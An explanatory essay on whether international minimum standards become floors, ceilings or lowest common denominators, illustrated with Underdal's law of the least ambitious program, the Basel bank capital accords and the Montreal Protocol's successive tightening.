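# Whether international minimum standards become ceilings or lowest common denominators

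## What a minimum standard is and how it can disappoint

An international minimum standard is a level of protection that every party to an agreement must meet and may exceed. Governments have agreed on such standards for bank capital, oil tanker construction and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 2023 they have also been discussing common rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Supporters expect minimum standards to raise protection where it is weakest and to become stricter over time. Critics expect negotiators to settle for whatever the least willing major party will accept, and they expect that no party will then do more than the standard requires.

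Suppose a group of countries agrees that factories must filter at least 90 percent of the dust out of their smoke. This standard is a floor, because members may require more than 90 percent but not less. It would also be a ceiling in law if the agreement barred members from requiring more, or a ceiling in practice if they were free to require more and none did. Critics who call it a lowest common denominator mean that it is no stricter than what the most reluctant of the countries whose consent was needed would accept.

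In law, harmonisation means bringing national rules into line, and European Union law uses two main forms of it. Minimum harmonisation leaves each member free to keep or adopt stricter rules, so one country can stay at 97 percent while its neighbours move up to 90. Maximum (or full) harmonisation bars members from going below or above the common rule, so all of them require exactly 90 percent and a filter maker can sell one model everywhere. *The Desirability of 'Weak' Form Legal Harmonization* (Humphery-Jenner, 2012) describes a looser arrangement in which members may opt out of some provisions and define vague terms for themselves, neither of which a true minimum allows. Drafters who want to make clear that members may exceed the minimum add a savings clause, such as "nothing in this agreement prevents a member from requiring more than 90 percent". A minimum that members later raise, say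 to 95 percent and then to 98, and seldom lower is an upward ratchet.

### Why governments want common minima

A government that wants cleaner air may hesitate to require better filters because factories might move across the border. If its neighbours reason the same way, each country keeps its rules laxer than it would like, and all would be better off tightening them together. A common minimum removes the advantage a country gains by setting laxer rules than its neighbours.

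This danger is usually called a race to the bottom, and the usual example is American company law. A company can take its charter from any state and do business in all the others, so states relaxed their chartering rules to win the revenue, and Delaware won the competition. Vogel and Kagan (2002) write in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that "Delaware's floor became a ceiling for other states". This happened without any agreement between the states, so critics who blame a treaty for its members' weak standards may be blaming the wrong cause.

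The evidence that firms flee strict rules was weak when Vogel and Kagan reviewed it. Environmental regulation had had little effect on where companies located, partly because compliance was a modest cost for most of them. Large, strict markets can also raise standards elsewhere, because exporters that must already meet Californian rules have a reason to want the same rules at home, where their rivals would have to meet them too. But the fear of losing business can shape legislation even if it isn't well founded. Some scholars describe a "political drag", in which this fear holds governments back from rules their citizens want. A common minimum could therefore help even where few factories would have moved.

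### Three complaints and the evidence for each

Critics of minimum standards often make three separate claims at once: that the floor is too low, that it is low because the regulated industry shaped it, and that it holds back governments that would have gone higher. A floor can be too low without any lobbying, because a country whose agreement was needed was poor or indifferent. Industry lobbying can also raise a floor, if the leading firms already meet the stricter level and want their competitors to pay to meet it too.

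Whether a floor is too low depends on the comparison. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, discuss a score built from the result under the agreement, the result there would have been without it, and the best result the parties could have reached together:

effectiveness = (actual result − result without agreement) ÷ (best joint result − result without agreement)

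A score of 0 means that the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means that it achieved everything possible. A floor that scores 0.3 is far from the ideal but better than no agreement, so a critic and a defender can both be right about it. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000) applied the measure to two treaties on cross-border air pollution in Europe and found positive effects.

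Both ends of the scale are hard to define. The political scientist Oran Young objected that a baseline with no cooperation at all makes the agreement look better than it is, and that people disagree about what the best joint result is. Hovi and colleagues reply that the baseline need not be the worst case, because governments may coordinate somewhat without a treaty. A critic should show that the parties could have provided more protection, and a defender should show what members did before the agreement and what comparable outsiders did after it. A higher minimum is also not always more protective. Humphery-Jenner cites work by the economists Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk, who argue that a strict law without enforcement can be worse than none, because the law-abiding comply and everyone else takes advantage of them.

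The claim about industry is that regulatory capture occurs, meaning that rule-making serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. This claim also needs a comparison, because nobody can say that policy has departed from the public interest without first defining that interest, as Engstrom (2013) points out. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes comparing policy with the aims a legislature has written into its statutes, and treats capture as a matter of degree. An international standard could similarly be compared with the stated aims of its treaty.

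Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people who allege capture too often settle for showing that it is plausible. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made useful to the railroads. The letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also requires intent and action by the industry. For a minimum standard, then, good evidence would be a stricter draft, a record of firms working to weaken it, a weaker final text, and no better explanation for the change, such as cost or a reluctant government. Firms' satisfaction with the result shows little, because they may already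 have paid to comply. Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, hold that powerful firms can hijack regulation most easily at the global level. Their argument is a good reason to look for this evidence, but it can't replace it.

To show that a floor holds countries back, we need evidence that a government dropped a stricter rule, or one it was about to adopt, because of the common standard. Perhaps a trading partner challenged the rule in court, or ministers told parliament that the international level was enough. Finding every country at exactly 90 percent is not sufficient evidence, because they may all have wanted 90. Or some may have wanted 97 but feared losing factories, in which case competition held them back, and they might have chosen an even lower level without the floor. Economists have modelled how a floor changes the choices of countries above it, but a model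 cannot replace the record of what a particular government gave up.

### The law of the least ambitious program

The best-known explanation of low minimum standards is the law of the least ambitious program, which the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal set out in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. If an arrangement requires agreement among all the significant parties, and they consider it only on its own merits, then "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This can happen without any lobbying. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) lists the law's assumptions: decisions need unanimity, governments weigh the expected consequences, and each cares only about its own gains. Underdal later restricted the veto to pivotal parties, those the agreement cannot do without. For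 example, the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, entered into force even though the United States repudiated it.

To illustrate the law with numbers, suppose three parties have to agree on how strict a rule should be. A would like a strictness of 2, B 6 and C 10. There is currently no rule, which counts as 0. Each party's dissatisfaction is the distance between the rule and its ideal, so a rule that is too strict by 2 is as bad for that party as one that is too lax by 2.

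| Common level | A (ideal 2) | B (ideal 6) | C (ideal 10) | Total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

A is as dissatisfied with a floor of 4 as with no rule, so it accepts anything up to 4. Likewise, B accepts up to 12 and C up to 20. If all three must agree, the floor can be no higher than 4. C would consider that poor, but it is twice what A would have chosen, and it cuts total dissatisfaction from 18 to 10. If the best joint result is 6, where total dissatisfaction is smallest, a floor of 4 scores 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67, on the effectiveness measure.

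The level the parties agree on, between 0 and 4, depends on procedure, and Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting alone can decide it. Suppose that levels 2 and 3 are both proposed and each needs unanimity. If the parties vote on 3 first, A vetoes it, knowing that the others will then accept 2 rather than nothing. If they vote on 2 first, C can veto it just as safely, because A will then accept 3.

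### Getting past the least willing party

Underdal's condition that the parties consider a measure "only on its own merits" excludes payments between them. If the floor moves from 4 to 6, A loses 2 points of satisfaction and B and C gain 2 each. If the parties can put a price on those points, B and C can together pay A the equivalent of 3 points, leaving all three better off. Payments will not raise the floor above 6, because above that level A and B together lose more than C gains.

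Penalties make refusal worse for A. If B and C threaten trade restrictions that would add 3 points to A's dissatisfaction, refusal leaves A at 5 instead of 2, and it will accept a floor as high as 7. Unlike a payment, this leaves A worse off than it was with no rule, and the threat works only if A believes that B and C would accept the damage to their own trade. Isolating a reluctant government can have a similar effect. When European governments negotiated emission limits for large combustion plants in the 1980s, under a unanimity rule, Britain was the least willing to agree. The others compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only government still opposed, and it gave way.

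Majority voting removes A's veto. If the parties can put any level to a vote against any other, 6 wins, because B sides with C against anything lower and with A against anything higher. Hovi and Sprinz describe how European talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s, and a switch to majority voting helped end the deadlock. Such switches are uncommon between states. In the database of environmental agreements Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the working rule in 79 percent of cases. Gilligan (2004) observes in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a state that loses a vote on a new treaty can still refuse to sign it.

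B and C could also go ahead without A. They would settle somewhere between 6 and 10, say at 8, while A stayed at 0. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, recommended getting around Underdal's law by involving fewer countries, chosen for their importance. But if most of the factories are in A, or can move there, a floor of 8 for two countries may protect people less than a floor of 4 for three.

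Many international organisations start as small clubs and expand. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that these tend to reach deeper cooperation than organisations that start with everybody. Gilligan illustrates the logic with eleven states, ranked from the keenest to the least keen, that choose one policy by majority vote. All eleven together would choose the sixth state's ideal policy, but the keenest five alone would choose the third's. The founders then admit the other states as those states become more willing. In the three-party example, B and C would start at 8 and admit A once its ideal had risen to 4, when it could accept 8.

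There are two good objections to this. Bodansky (2016), in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*, judged the Paris Agreement a firmer base to build on than the more ambitious Kyoto Protocol, though he thought it far too early to call Paris a success. Gilligan objects that the conflict between many members and deep commitments comes from assuming that every state must adopt the same level. In his model, a treaty can set a different level for each state. Four states each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth, more reluctant, emits 2. In a treaty among all five, the reluctant state cuts only to 1.34, the proposing state to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of 2.18. If the reluctant state is left out, those three cut only to 0.33 each and the total is 3.47. The model makes the strong assumption that any invited state can block the treaty, so none can stay out and benefit from the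 others' cuts. A minimum standard lets keen states do more than reluctant ones but, unlike a treaty of this kind, does not commit them to doing more.

### Once a floor exists

Underdal's law describes how governments make a new agreement, where failure leaves each government to go its own way. Hovi and Sprinz point out that once a rule is in force, failure to agree usually leaves the rule in place, so the veto helps governments that want to keep it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member could stop the Council from lifting them.

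If the floor in the example starts at 4 instead of 0, A would still like 2, but B and C refuse to lower it. B and C would like more than 4, but A refuses to raise it, so the floor stays at 4 until A changes its mind. If cheaper filters raise A's ideal to 5, A will accept anything up to 6, and the floor can rise to 6. If A's ideal later falls back to 2, the others can keep the floor at 6, provided that A cannot easily withdraw. The floor can therefore ratchet upward without any change in the voting rule. In a 1988 article on the European Community, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a drawback of the same mechanism: when circumstances change, an old rule can become a poor one, and a single member that still prefers it can stop the others from replacing it.

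## Bank capital: the Basel accords since 1988

Banks fund most of their lending with borrowed money, and the less of their own money, or capital, they put in, the sooner losses leave them unable to repay depositors. Since 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, has published minimum capital requirements. The committee has no legal power over its members, but they agree to write its accords into their own law and may set stricter rules. Because the committee adopts rules unanimously, Underdal's law predicts a minimum that its most reluctant member will accept.

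### What a capital ratio measures

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, and the best kind is common equity, the money of ordinary shareholders. Take a bank with $100 billion of assets, of which $20 billion are government bonds and $80 billion are loans to companies. The first accord, Basel I, gave each kind of asset a risk weight. As Lall explains in *From failure to failure* (2012), government bonds had a weight of zero and company loans a weight of 100 percent. The minimum was 8 percent of the weighted total:

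risk-weighted assets = (20 × 0%) + (80 × 100%) = 80

required capital = 8% × 80 = 6.4

The bank needs $6.4 billion of capital and can borrow the other $93.6 billion. If it loses $4 billion on its loans, shareholders bear the loss and depositors are safe. Only $1.6 billion of the capital, equal to 2 percent of risk-weighted assets, had to be common equity. The rest could take weaker forms, including some long-term debt.

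Banks prefer to hold less capital. Lall writes that debt is cheaper than equity, largely because it enjoys tax advantages and an implicit government guarantee. A government that requires more capital than its neighbours do therefore raises its own banks' costs.

American regulators worried about Japan in the 1980s, when Japanese banks were expanding abroad on thin capital. In January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced a common standard of their own, implying that foreign banks in New York and London might have to meet it too. Japanese banks could not do without those two cities. Japan, the least willing party, was won over by this threat and by a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. It joined the talks, and the committee adopted the 8 percent minimum in July 1988. Capital in the banking system rose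 sharply as the accord took effect in the early 1990s. Countries tended to apply the accord as strictly or as laxly as they had regulated before 1988, so the minimum did not at first lower standards in the strict ones.

### Basel II: the same 8 percent, less capital

By the late 1990s banks had learned to satisfy Basel I without becoming safer. A loan to a solid company and a customer's overdraft required the same capital, so a bank could move into riskier and more profitable lending without holding more capital. It could also shift loans off its balance sheet. In 1999 the committee set out to replace the accord, and one of its stated aims was to "at least maintain the current overall level of capital in the system".

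Basel II, agreed in 2004, kept the 8 percent requirement but let the largest banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. If the bank above used a model that weighted its company loans at 60 percent instead of 100, its risk-weighted assets would fall from $80 billion to $48 billion and its required capital from $6.4 billion to $3.84 billion. The $4 billion loss that it could absorb under Basel I would then wipe out its capital.

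Regulators expected the reduction. Lall cites an official American study which found that minimum requirements would fall by 15.5 percent on average for banks using the models. A 2006 study by the committee itself found that they would fall by as much as 26.7 percent for those banks and rise by 1.7 percent for banks on the standard weights. By the committee's own measure, then, the minimum had fallen, although its headline number had not changed.

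### Did the banks capture it?

Lall's explanation is that the largest banks reached the committee first. A former chairman of the committee had helped found their lobby, the Institute of International Finance in Washington. In 1995 the institute's managing director and the committee's chairman agreed to hold informal, strictly confidential talks. By November 1997, almost a year before the committee announced its review, the institute was pressing for internal models. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve warned in 1998 that such models were opaque or immature, and the committee's first draft covered them in only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000 every committee member supported using them. Smaller banks learned how far the plans had advanced when the second draft appeared in 2001. "We didn't get involved until what turned out to be a late stage," an official of an American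 community banks' association told Lall. When five developing countries protested in 2002, the committee's chairman accused them of trying to derail the process.

The evidence on models is suggestive, but Basel I's weights were crude, and a regulator could have favoured models without any pressure. Lall's case is stronger on securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling slices of the bundle. The 1999 draft gave the safest-rated slices a weight of 20 percent. After two industry lobbies called the treatment of such assets excessive, the committee cut the weight to 7 percent in the final text for banks with their own models, but kept it at 20 percent for smaller banks. For banks with their own models, the capital required for $10 billion of these slices fell from $160 million to $56 million. Rated slices of this kind were among the assets that lost most in the crisis of 2007 to 2009.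 The committee also dropped a proposed charge for credit derivatives after the derivatives industry lobbied against it. A former member later admitted to Lall that "we went too far on capital relief for the trading book", the assets that banks hold to trade.

Others who studied the same negotiations doubt that the banks had such control. In *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), which draws on archives and interviews with participants, Young agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access but finds that it often failed to bring influence, and that the influence they did have sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. No single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed, and conflict between firms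 strongly affected its chances. The regulators also held firm on at least one costly measure, a capital charge for operational risk, such as fraud or system failure. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators talk tough in Basel's CP3* that they were serious about the charge despite heavy lobbying.

Goldbach counted how many of each actor's proposals ended up in Basel II. International banks had 17 accepted and 26 rejected, a success rate of 40 percent. The Basel Committee itself had 28 accepted and 17 rejected, or 62 percent. The count supports Young, but it gives every proposal the same weight, and permission to use internal models may have mattered more to the large banks than all 26 of their rejected proposals.

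Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used leaked records to compare the positions of American, British, French, German and Japanese regulators on Basel II and III with those of their banks. A regulator was 30 percent more likely to oppose a rule if its country's largest banks opposed it. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even where those banks together held a larger share of the market. Regulators who had once worked for large banks sided with them most. On 11 of 30 issues, rules were at least partly diluted or delayed, most often where a rule would have hit one country's leading banks harder than another's.

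The other 19 issues showed no dilution, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the committee does whatever large banks ask. But the measure starts from the published proposal, so it misses the early, private influence that Lall describes. Large banks seem to have won the concessions that mattered most to them in Basel II and lost many other arguments. They won partly through their own governments, each of which could block a rule, so the least willing government and the banks often pressed for the same outcome.

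### Basel III: a crisis raises the floor

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, took over the agenda and ordered higher minimums by the end of 2010. The head of the Institute of International Finance complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". The committee then resumed the technical work. The institute forecast that raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1 percent by 2015. An official study estimated the loss at 0.38 percent over five years.

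Basel III raised the minimum for common equity from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, under a stricter definition of what counts. It also added a buffer of 2.5 percent. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses, so in practice the floor is 7 percent. Lall (2011) still calls this a failure, pointing to the phase-in until 2019 and to Bank of England economists who thought a ratio at least twice as high would be closer to the best level. Commain (2022) disagrees, finding that two of the measures banks fought hardest passed without important concessions. These were a surcharge for the largest banks and a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Lall had expected the leverage ratio to stay non-binding until at least 2018, and it became binding that year, at 3 percent.

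The committee had left the banks' models in place and next set out to limit them with an "output floor", a lower bound on the risk-weighted assets that a model can produce. Andreas Dombret, head of supervision at Germany's central bank, called such floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015. In November 2016 he listed avoiding one as one of Germany's two negotiating aims. Haselmann and colleagues interpret the reversal as support for Germany's largest bank. The European Union's top two officials also pressed the committee that autumn not to raise requirements significantly, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Gain Ground in Effort to Blunt Basel Revamp* (2016). The compromise of December 2017 set the floor at 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. For the example bank, whose standard weights give 80, the floor is 58.

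| Rules | Risk-weighted assets ($bn) | Common equity required | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | 80 | 2% | 1.60 |
| Basel II (2004), own model | 48 | 2% | 0.96 |
| Basel III (2010), own model | 48 | 7% | 3.36 |
| Basel III with the 2017 output floor | 58 | 7% | 4.06 |

This bank's minimum for the strongest capital fell by 40 percent in 2004 and is now two and a half times its 1988 level. The increase is mostly in the quality of capital required. When weaker forms of capital are also counted, Basel III requires 10.5 percent, or $6.09 billion, slightly less than the $6.4 billion required in 1988.

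### Above the floor, and below it

The Basel accords have not prevented members from setting stricter requirements, and several have done so. Singapore's minimum for common equity is 6.5 percent, or 9 percent with the capital conservation buffer, against Basel's 4.5 and 7 percent. After the 2008 financial crisis, Switzerland decided to require 10 percent from its two big banks. Canada, Switzerland and the United States all had their own leverage ratios before Basel III introduced one.

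In 2011 the European Commission tried to make Basel III a ceiling as well as a minimum. It proposed a regulation that would apply directly and identically in every member state, which amounted to maximum harmonisation of the main ratios. It argued that a single market needs a single rulebook and that a country acting alone could push risks onto its neighbours. Britain and Sweden, which both had large banking sectors, objected because they wanted more capital than Basel required. A British government commission had recommended 10 percent for large retail banks, and Sweden planned 12 percent for its four biggest banks by 2015. At a finance ministers' meeting in May 2012, George Osborne, the British chancellor, refused to endorse a draft that in his view did not even implement Basel.

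The law of 2013 gave the two governments most of what they wanted. A member state could add a buffer of up to 3 percent against risks to its financial system without asking permission. From 2015 it could go up to 5 percent on domestic lending after hearing the Commission's opinion, and beyond that it needed the Commission's approval. The two governments had come close to losing stricter rules they had already planned. The Basel minimum allowed those rules, but the wish for uniform rules inside the single market created pressure against them.

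Osborne's other complaint, that the European text fell short of Basel, proved correct. In its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), the Basel Committee graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" overall, the third of four grades. Eight of the 14 parts were compliant and four were largely compliant. The part on banks' internal models was materially non-compliant, mainly because of its treatment of loans to companies, small businesses and governments. The part on derivatives was non-compliant because the EU had exempted some derivatives from a capital charge. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that the United States was "largely compliant" and that every other jurisdiction assessed by then had passed.

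The grades compare legal texts with the accord and do not cover how supervisors behave or whether the banks hold enough capital. Still, for a large enough party, the standard is closer to a recommendation than a binding minimum. The EU had nine members on the committee that agreed the standard, then adopted something weaker with no penalty beyond embarrassment.

### UBS and the appeal to other countries' levels

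Switzerland has been testing how far one country can go beyond the Basel minimum since March 2023, when its second-largest bank, Credit Suisse, collapsed and UBS took it over. The dispute is over UBS's foreign subsidiaries. Suppose the Swiss parent funds a $50 billion stake in a subsidiary half with equity and half with debt. If the stake loses $30 billion of its value, the loss exceeds the $25 billion of equity behind it and reduces the capital that protects the parent's creditors. The Basel minimum applies mainly to a banking group as a whole and leaves this problem largely to national supervisors.

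The Swiss government proposed that common equity should cover the whole value of such stakes. UBS replied in 2025 that the requirement would be disproportionate and out of line with those of other countries. This reply used the international level as a benchmark for what is reasonable, so that a country has to justify going above it. The bank was more open to a compromise that would let it meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, whose holders can lose their money when a bank gets into trouble. Its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called that solution "bearable", according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026).

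The upper house of parliament was less accommodating, voting 29 to 16 on 23 September 2026 for 90 percent coverage with common equity (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). UBS estimated that this would add about $16 billion to the parent bank's requirement (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). The lower house's economic committee backed the same 90 percent on 24 November (*Lex UBS*, news report, 2026). Foy writes in *'Switzerland has spoken'. Will UBS leave?* (2026) that the bank's options include retaining billions of dollars of extra capital or shrinking its business abroad.

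Arguments that Switzerland should keep to international levels have so far failed to prevent a stricter rule. The upper house reduced the government's proposed 100 percent requirement to 90 percent, but this is a small concession and could have had domestic causes. Switzerland also has an unusually strong reason to be stricter than other countries, because the failure of its one remaining giant bank could overwhelm the state.

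### Waiting for the United States

Larger economies have been more cautious about the rules agreed in 2017. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and estimated that it would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. The banks campaigned against it. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, announced a revision that would have cut the increase to about 9 percent for the biggest banks. Neither version took effect. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, took over in 2025 and began writing a new one. In November 2025 American regulators also relaxed the extra leverage requirement they had placed on their largest banks on top of Basel's 3 percent minimum.

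The EU and Britain then delayed too. The European Commission applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks, first to 2026 and then to 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans and the need for fair competition. That same month, the Bank of England moved its start date to January 2027, also because it wanted more clarity about the United States. In 1987 the two largest financial centres had used access to their markets to press a reluctant Japan to accept higher standards, but nobody had comparable leverage over the United States, the largest market, when it was reluctant.

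The minimum capital standard has risen over the whole period, but it is a poor example of an upward ratchet. It rose in 1988 because two governments could threaten a third, and in 2010 because a crisis had brought heads of government into decisions about bank capital. In the calmer years between and since, large banks and the governments that represent their interests have weakened or delayed it. Members' power to veto changes to an existing standard did not prevent this, because they agreed to softer risk weights while leaving the 8 percent requirement unchanged, and adopted parts of the accord late or incompletely.

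## Ozone: the Montreal Protocol and its repeated tightening

Defenders of minimum standards often cite the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone. Ozone forms a layer high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The main chemicals destroying it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam and for cleaning electronics. The treaty first required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1992, its members agreed that those countries would stop almost entirely by 1996.

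### How the required cuts grew

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* froze developed countries' use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989. It then required these countries to cut their use to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

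| Cut from the 1986 level in force in January | Montreal text (1987) | London (1990) | Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 1996 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 1997 | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| 1999 | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 2000 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Leaving aside small exemptions, a developed country that used 100 tonnes of these CFCs in 1986 could have used about 405 tonnes in total from 1995 to 2000 under the original text. The London schedule would have cut that total to 145 tonnes, and the Copenhagen schedule cut it to 25. Developing countries with low use per person got about ten more years and had to phase them out by 2010.

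The parties also kept adding chemicals, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts. In London, they added ten more CFCs and two solvents. In Copenhagen, they added the pesticide methyl bromide and the HCFCs, which industry was using as milder substitutes for CFCs. In Kigali in 2016, they added HFCs, the next substitutes, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80 percent by 2045, and a smaller group that starts later must cut them by 85 percent by 2047.

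### The machinery, article by article

Article 6 requires expert panels to review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. The parties then decide whether to tighten the schedules. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which contain the London cuts, cite these reviews as their basis.

Article 2 lets the parties tighten the limits on a listed chemical by an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. The London adjustments, agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991. The London Amendment, which added new chemicals, took effect in August 1992 and bound only the countries that had ratified it. An adjustment can be very small. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, in 1995, for example, tightened the cap on HCFCs by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight"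 in the formula.

If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority can adopt it. Since 1990 that majority has also had to include most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. This formally removes the veto on which the law of the least ambitious program depends, but the parties have never used the rule. A dispute over a committee seat in July 2026 threatened to produce the first vote in the treaty's history, according to a meeting record from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and the parties settled it by acclamation. Governments may have given way sooner because they knew they could lose a vote, but they may also have simply agreed, and decades of consensus don't show which.

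The original text also made tightening the default. The 50 percent cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted to stop at the 20 percent cut therefore had to build a large coalition.

Article 2 also contains a savings clause. The European Community used it to end its CFC production at the start of 1995, a year before the Copenhagen deadline. European Union law now requires a complete phase-out of HFCs by 2050, while the Kigali schedule requires only an 85 percent cut. The ozone minimum has therefore not become a ceiling in law or in practice.

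Under Article 4, parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or import from them products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A company gained little by moving a CFC plant to a non-member, because it could not sell to members from there. Each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join. The parties can also restrict trade with a member that breaks the rules, and did so for the first time in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs.

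Finally, a fund created in London under Article 10 pays the extra costs developing countries incur in complying. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $2 million on new equipment only because of the treaty, the fund can cover it. In effect, the keener parties paid reluctant ones to accept the minimum standards. China and India, which had stayed out in 1987, joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had promised the money.

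The fund's needs are now in dispute. An expert panel estimated them at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which, according to the Ozone Secretariat, $335 million was left over from earlier years. Donors had argued that the panel was costing "maximalist" scenarios and that previous funding rounds had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The unspent money gives that argument some support. But the total is little more than half the panel's lower estimate, and most developing countries have only just begun cutting HFCs.

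### DuPont and the arrival of substitutes

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. In the 1970s DuPont disputed the science but promised to stop production if the evidence became convincing. It also looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980, because few customers would pay more for one while CFCs were legal and cheap.

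In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group came out in favour of international limits. They had reason to fear that the United States would otherwise act alone and leave their European competitors unregulated. But the industry group wanted to limit growth in CFC production, not halve it. On 4 March 1988, six months after governments had signed the treaty, DuPont's chairman was still telling American senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs.

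Substitutes then arrived quickly. DuPont and its competitors built plants for HFCs, which sold for several times the price of CFCs. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water, or change the process so the boards needed no cleaning, and some saved money.

In 1987, most uses of CFCs had no substitute on the market, and companies had little reason to develop one until governments made clear that CFCs would become scarce. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that cheap substitutes made the treaty possible. By the time of the London and Copenhagen meetings, substitutes existed, partly because of the treaty, and the largest producer expected to sell them. Their availability explains much of the later tightening.

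### Would countries have made the cuts anyway?

The best-known sceptics are Murdoch and Sandler, whose *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997) treats each country's cuts as a contribution to a good that all countries share. In their model, countries do not cooperate, and each chooses the cut that suits it best given what the others are doing (Nash behaviour). A rich country will still make some cuts, because its own citizens gain enough to justify the cost. The American government estimated in 1988 that the benefits of controlling CFCs would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone.

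The model predicts that, among countries that value protection equally, cuts should rise with national income in nearly a straight line. The two economists tested this by comparing countries' CFC reductions in the late 1980s with their incomes, controlling for differences in taste, and found this pattern. Sandler and Murdoch reported in an earlier version of the work, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, that income and two measures of taste accounted for most of the variation between countries. They concluded that the early cuts were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily. If so, the first version of the treaty mostly recorded what its members already intended to do.

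Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record, and that they showed larger reductions than countries had reported to the UN. The method of filling the gaps also seemed to build in the link between income and cuts that the test was looking for. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers had these figures at the time, so they were the right ones for studying policymakers' choices. That is a fair point about what governments believed, but it does not show that the cuts took place. Even with perfect data, larger cuts by richer countries would not prove that countries acted alone, because cooperating countries might also expect the richest to cut most.

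Other studies have reached different conclusions. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, examined which countries ratified the treaty, and rejected the idea that free riding, meaning leaving the effort to others, explained their decisions. Their study, co-written by one of the original sceptics, found less free riding than theory would suggest.

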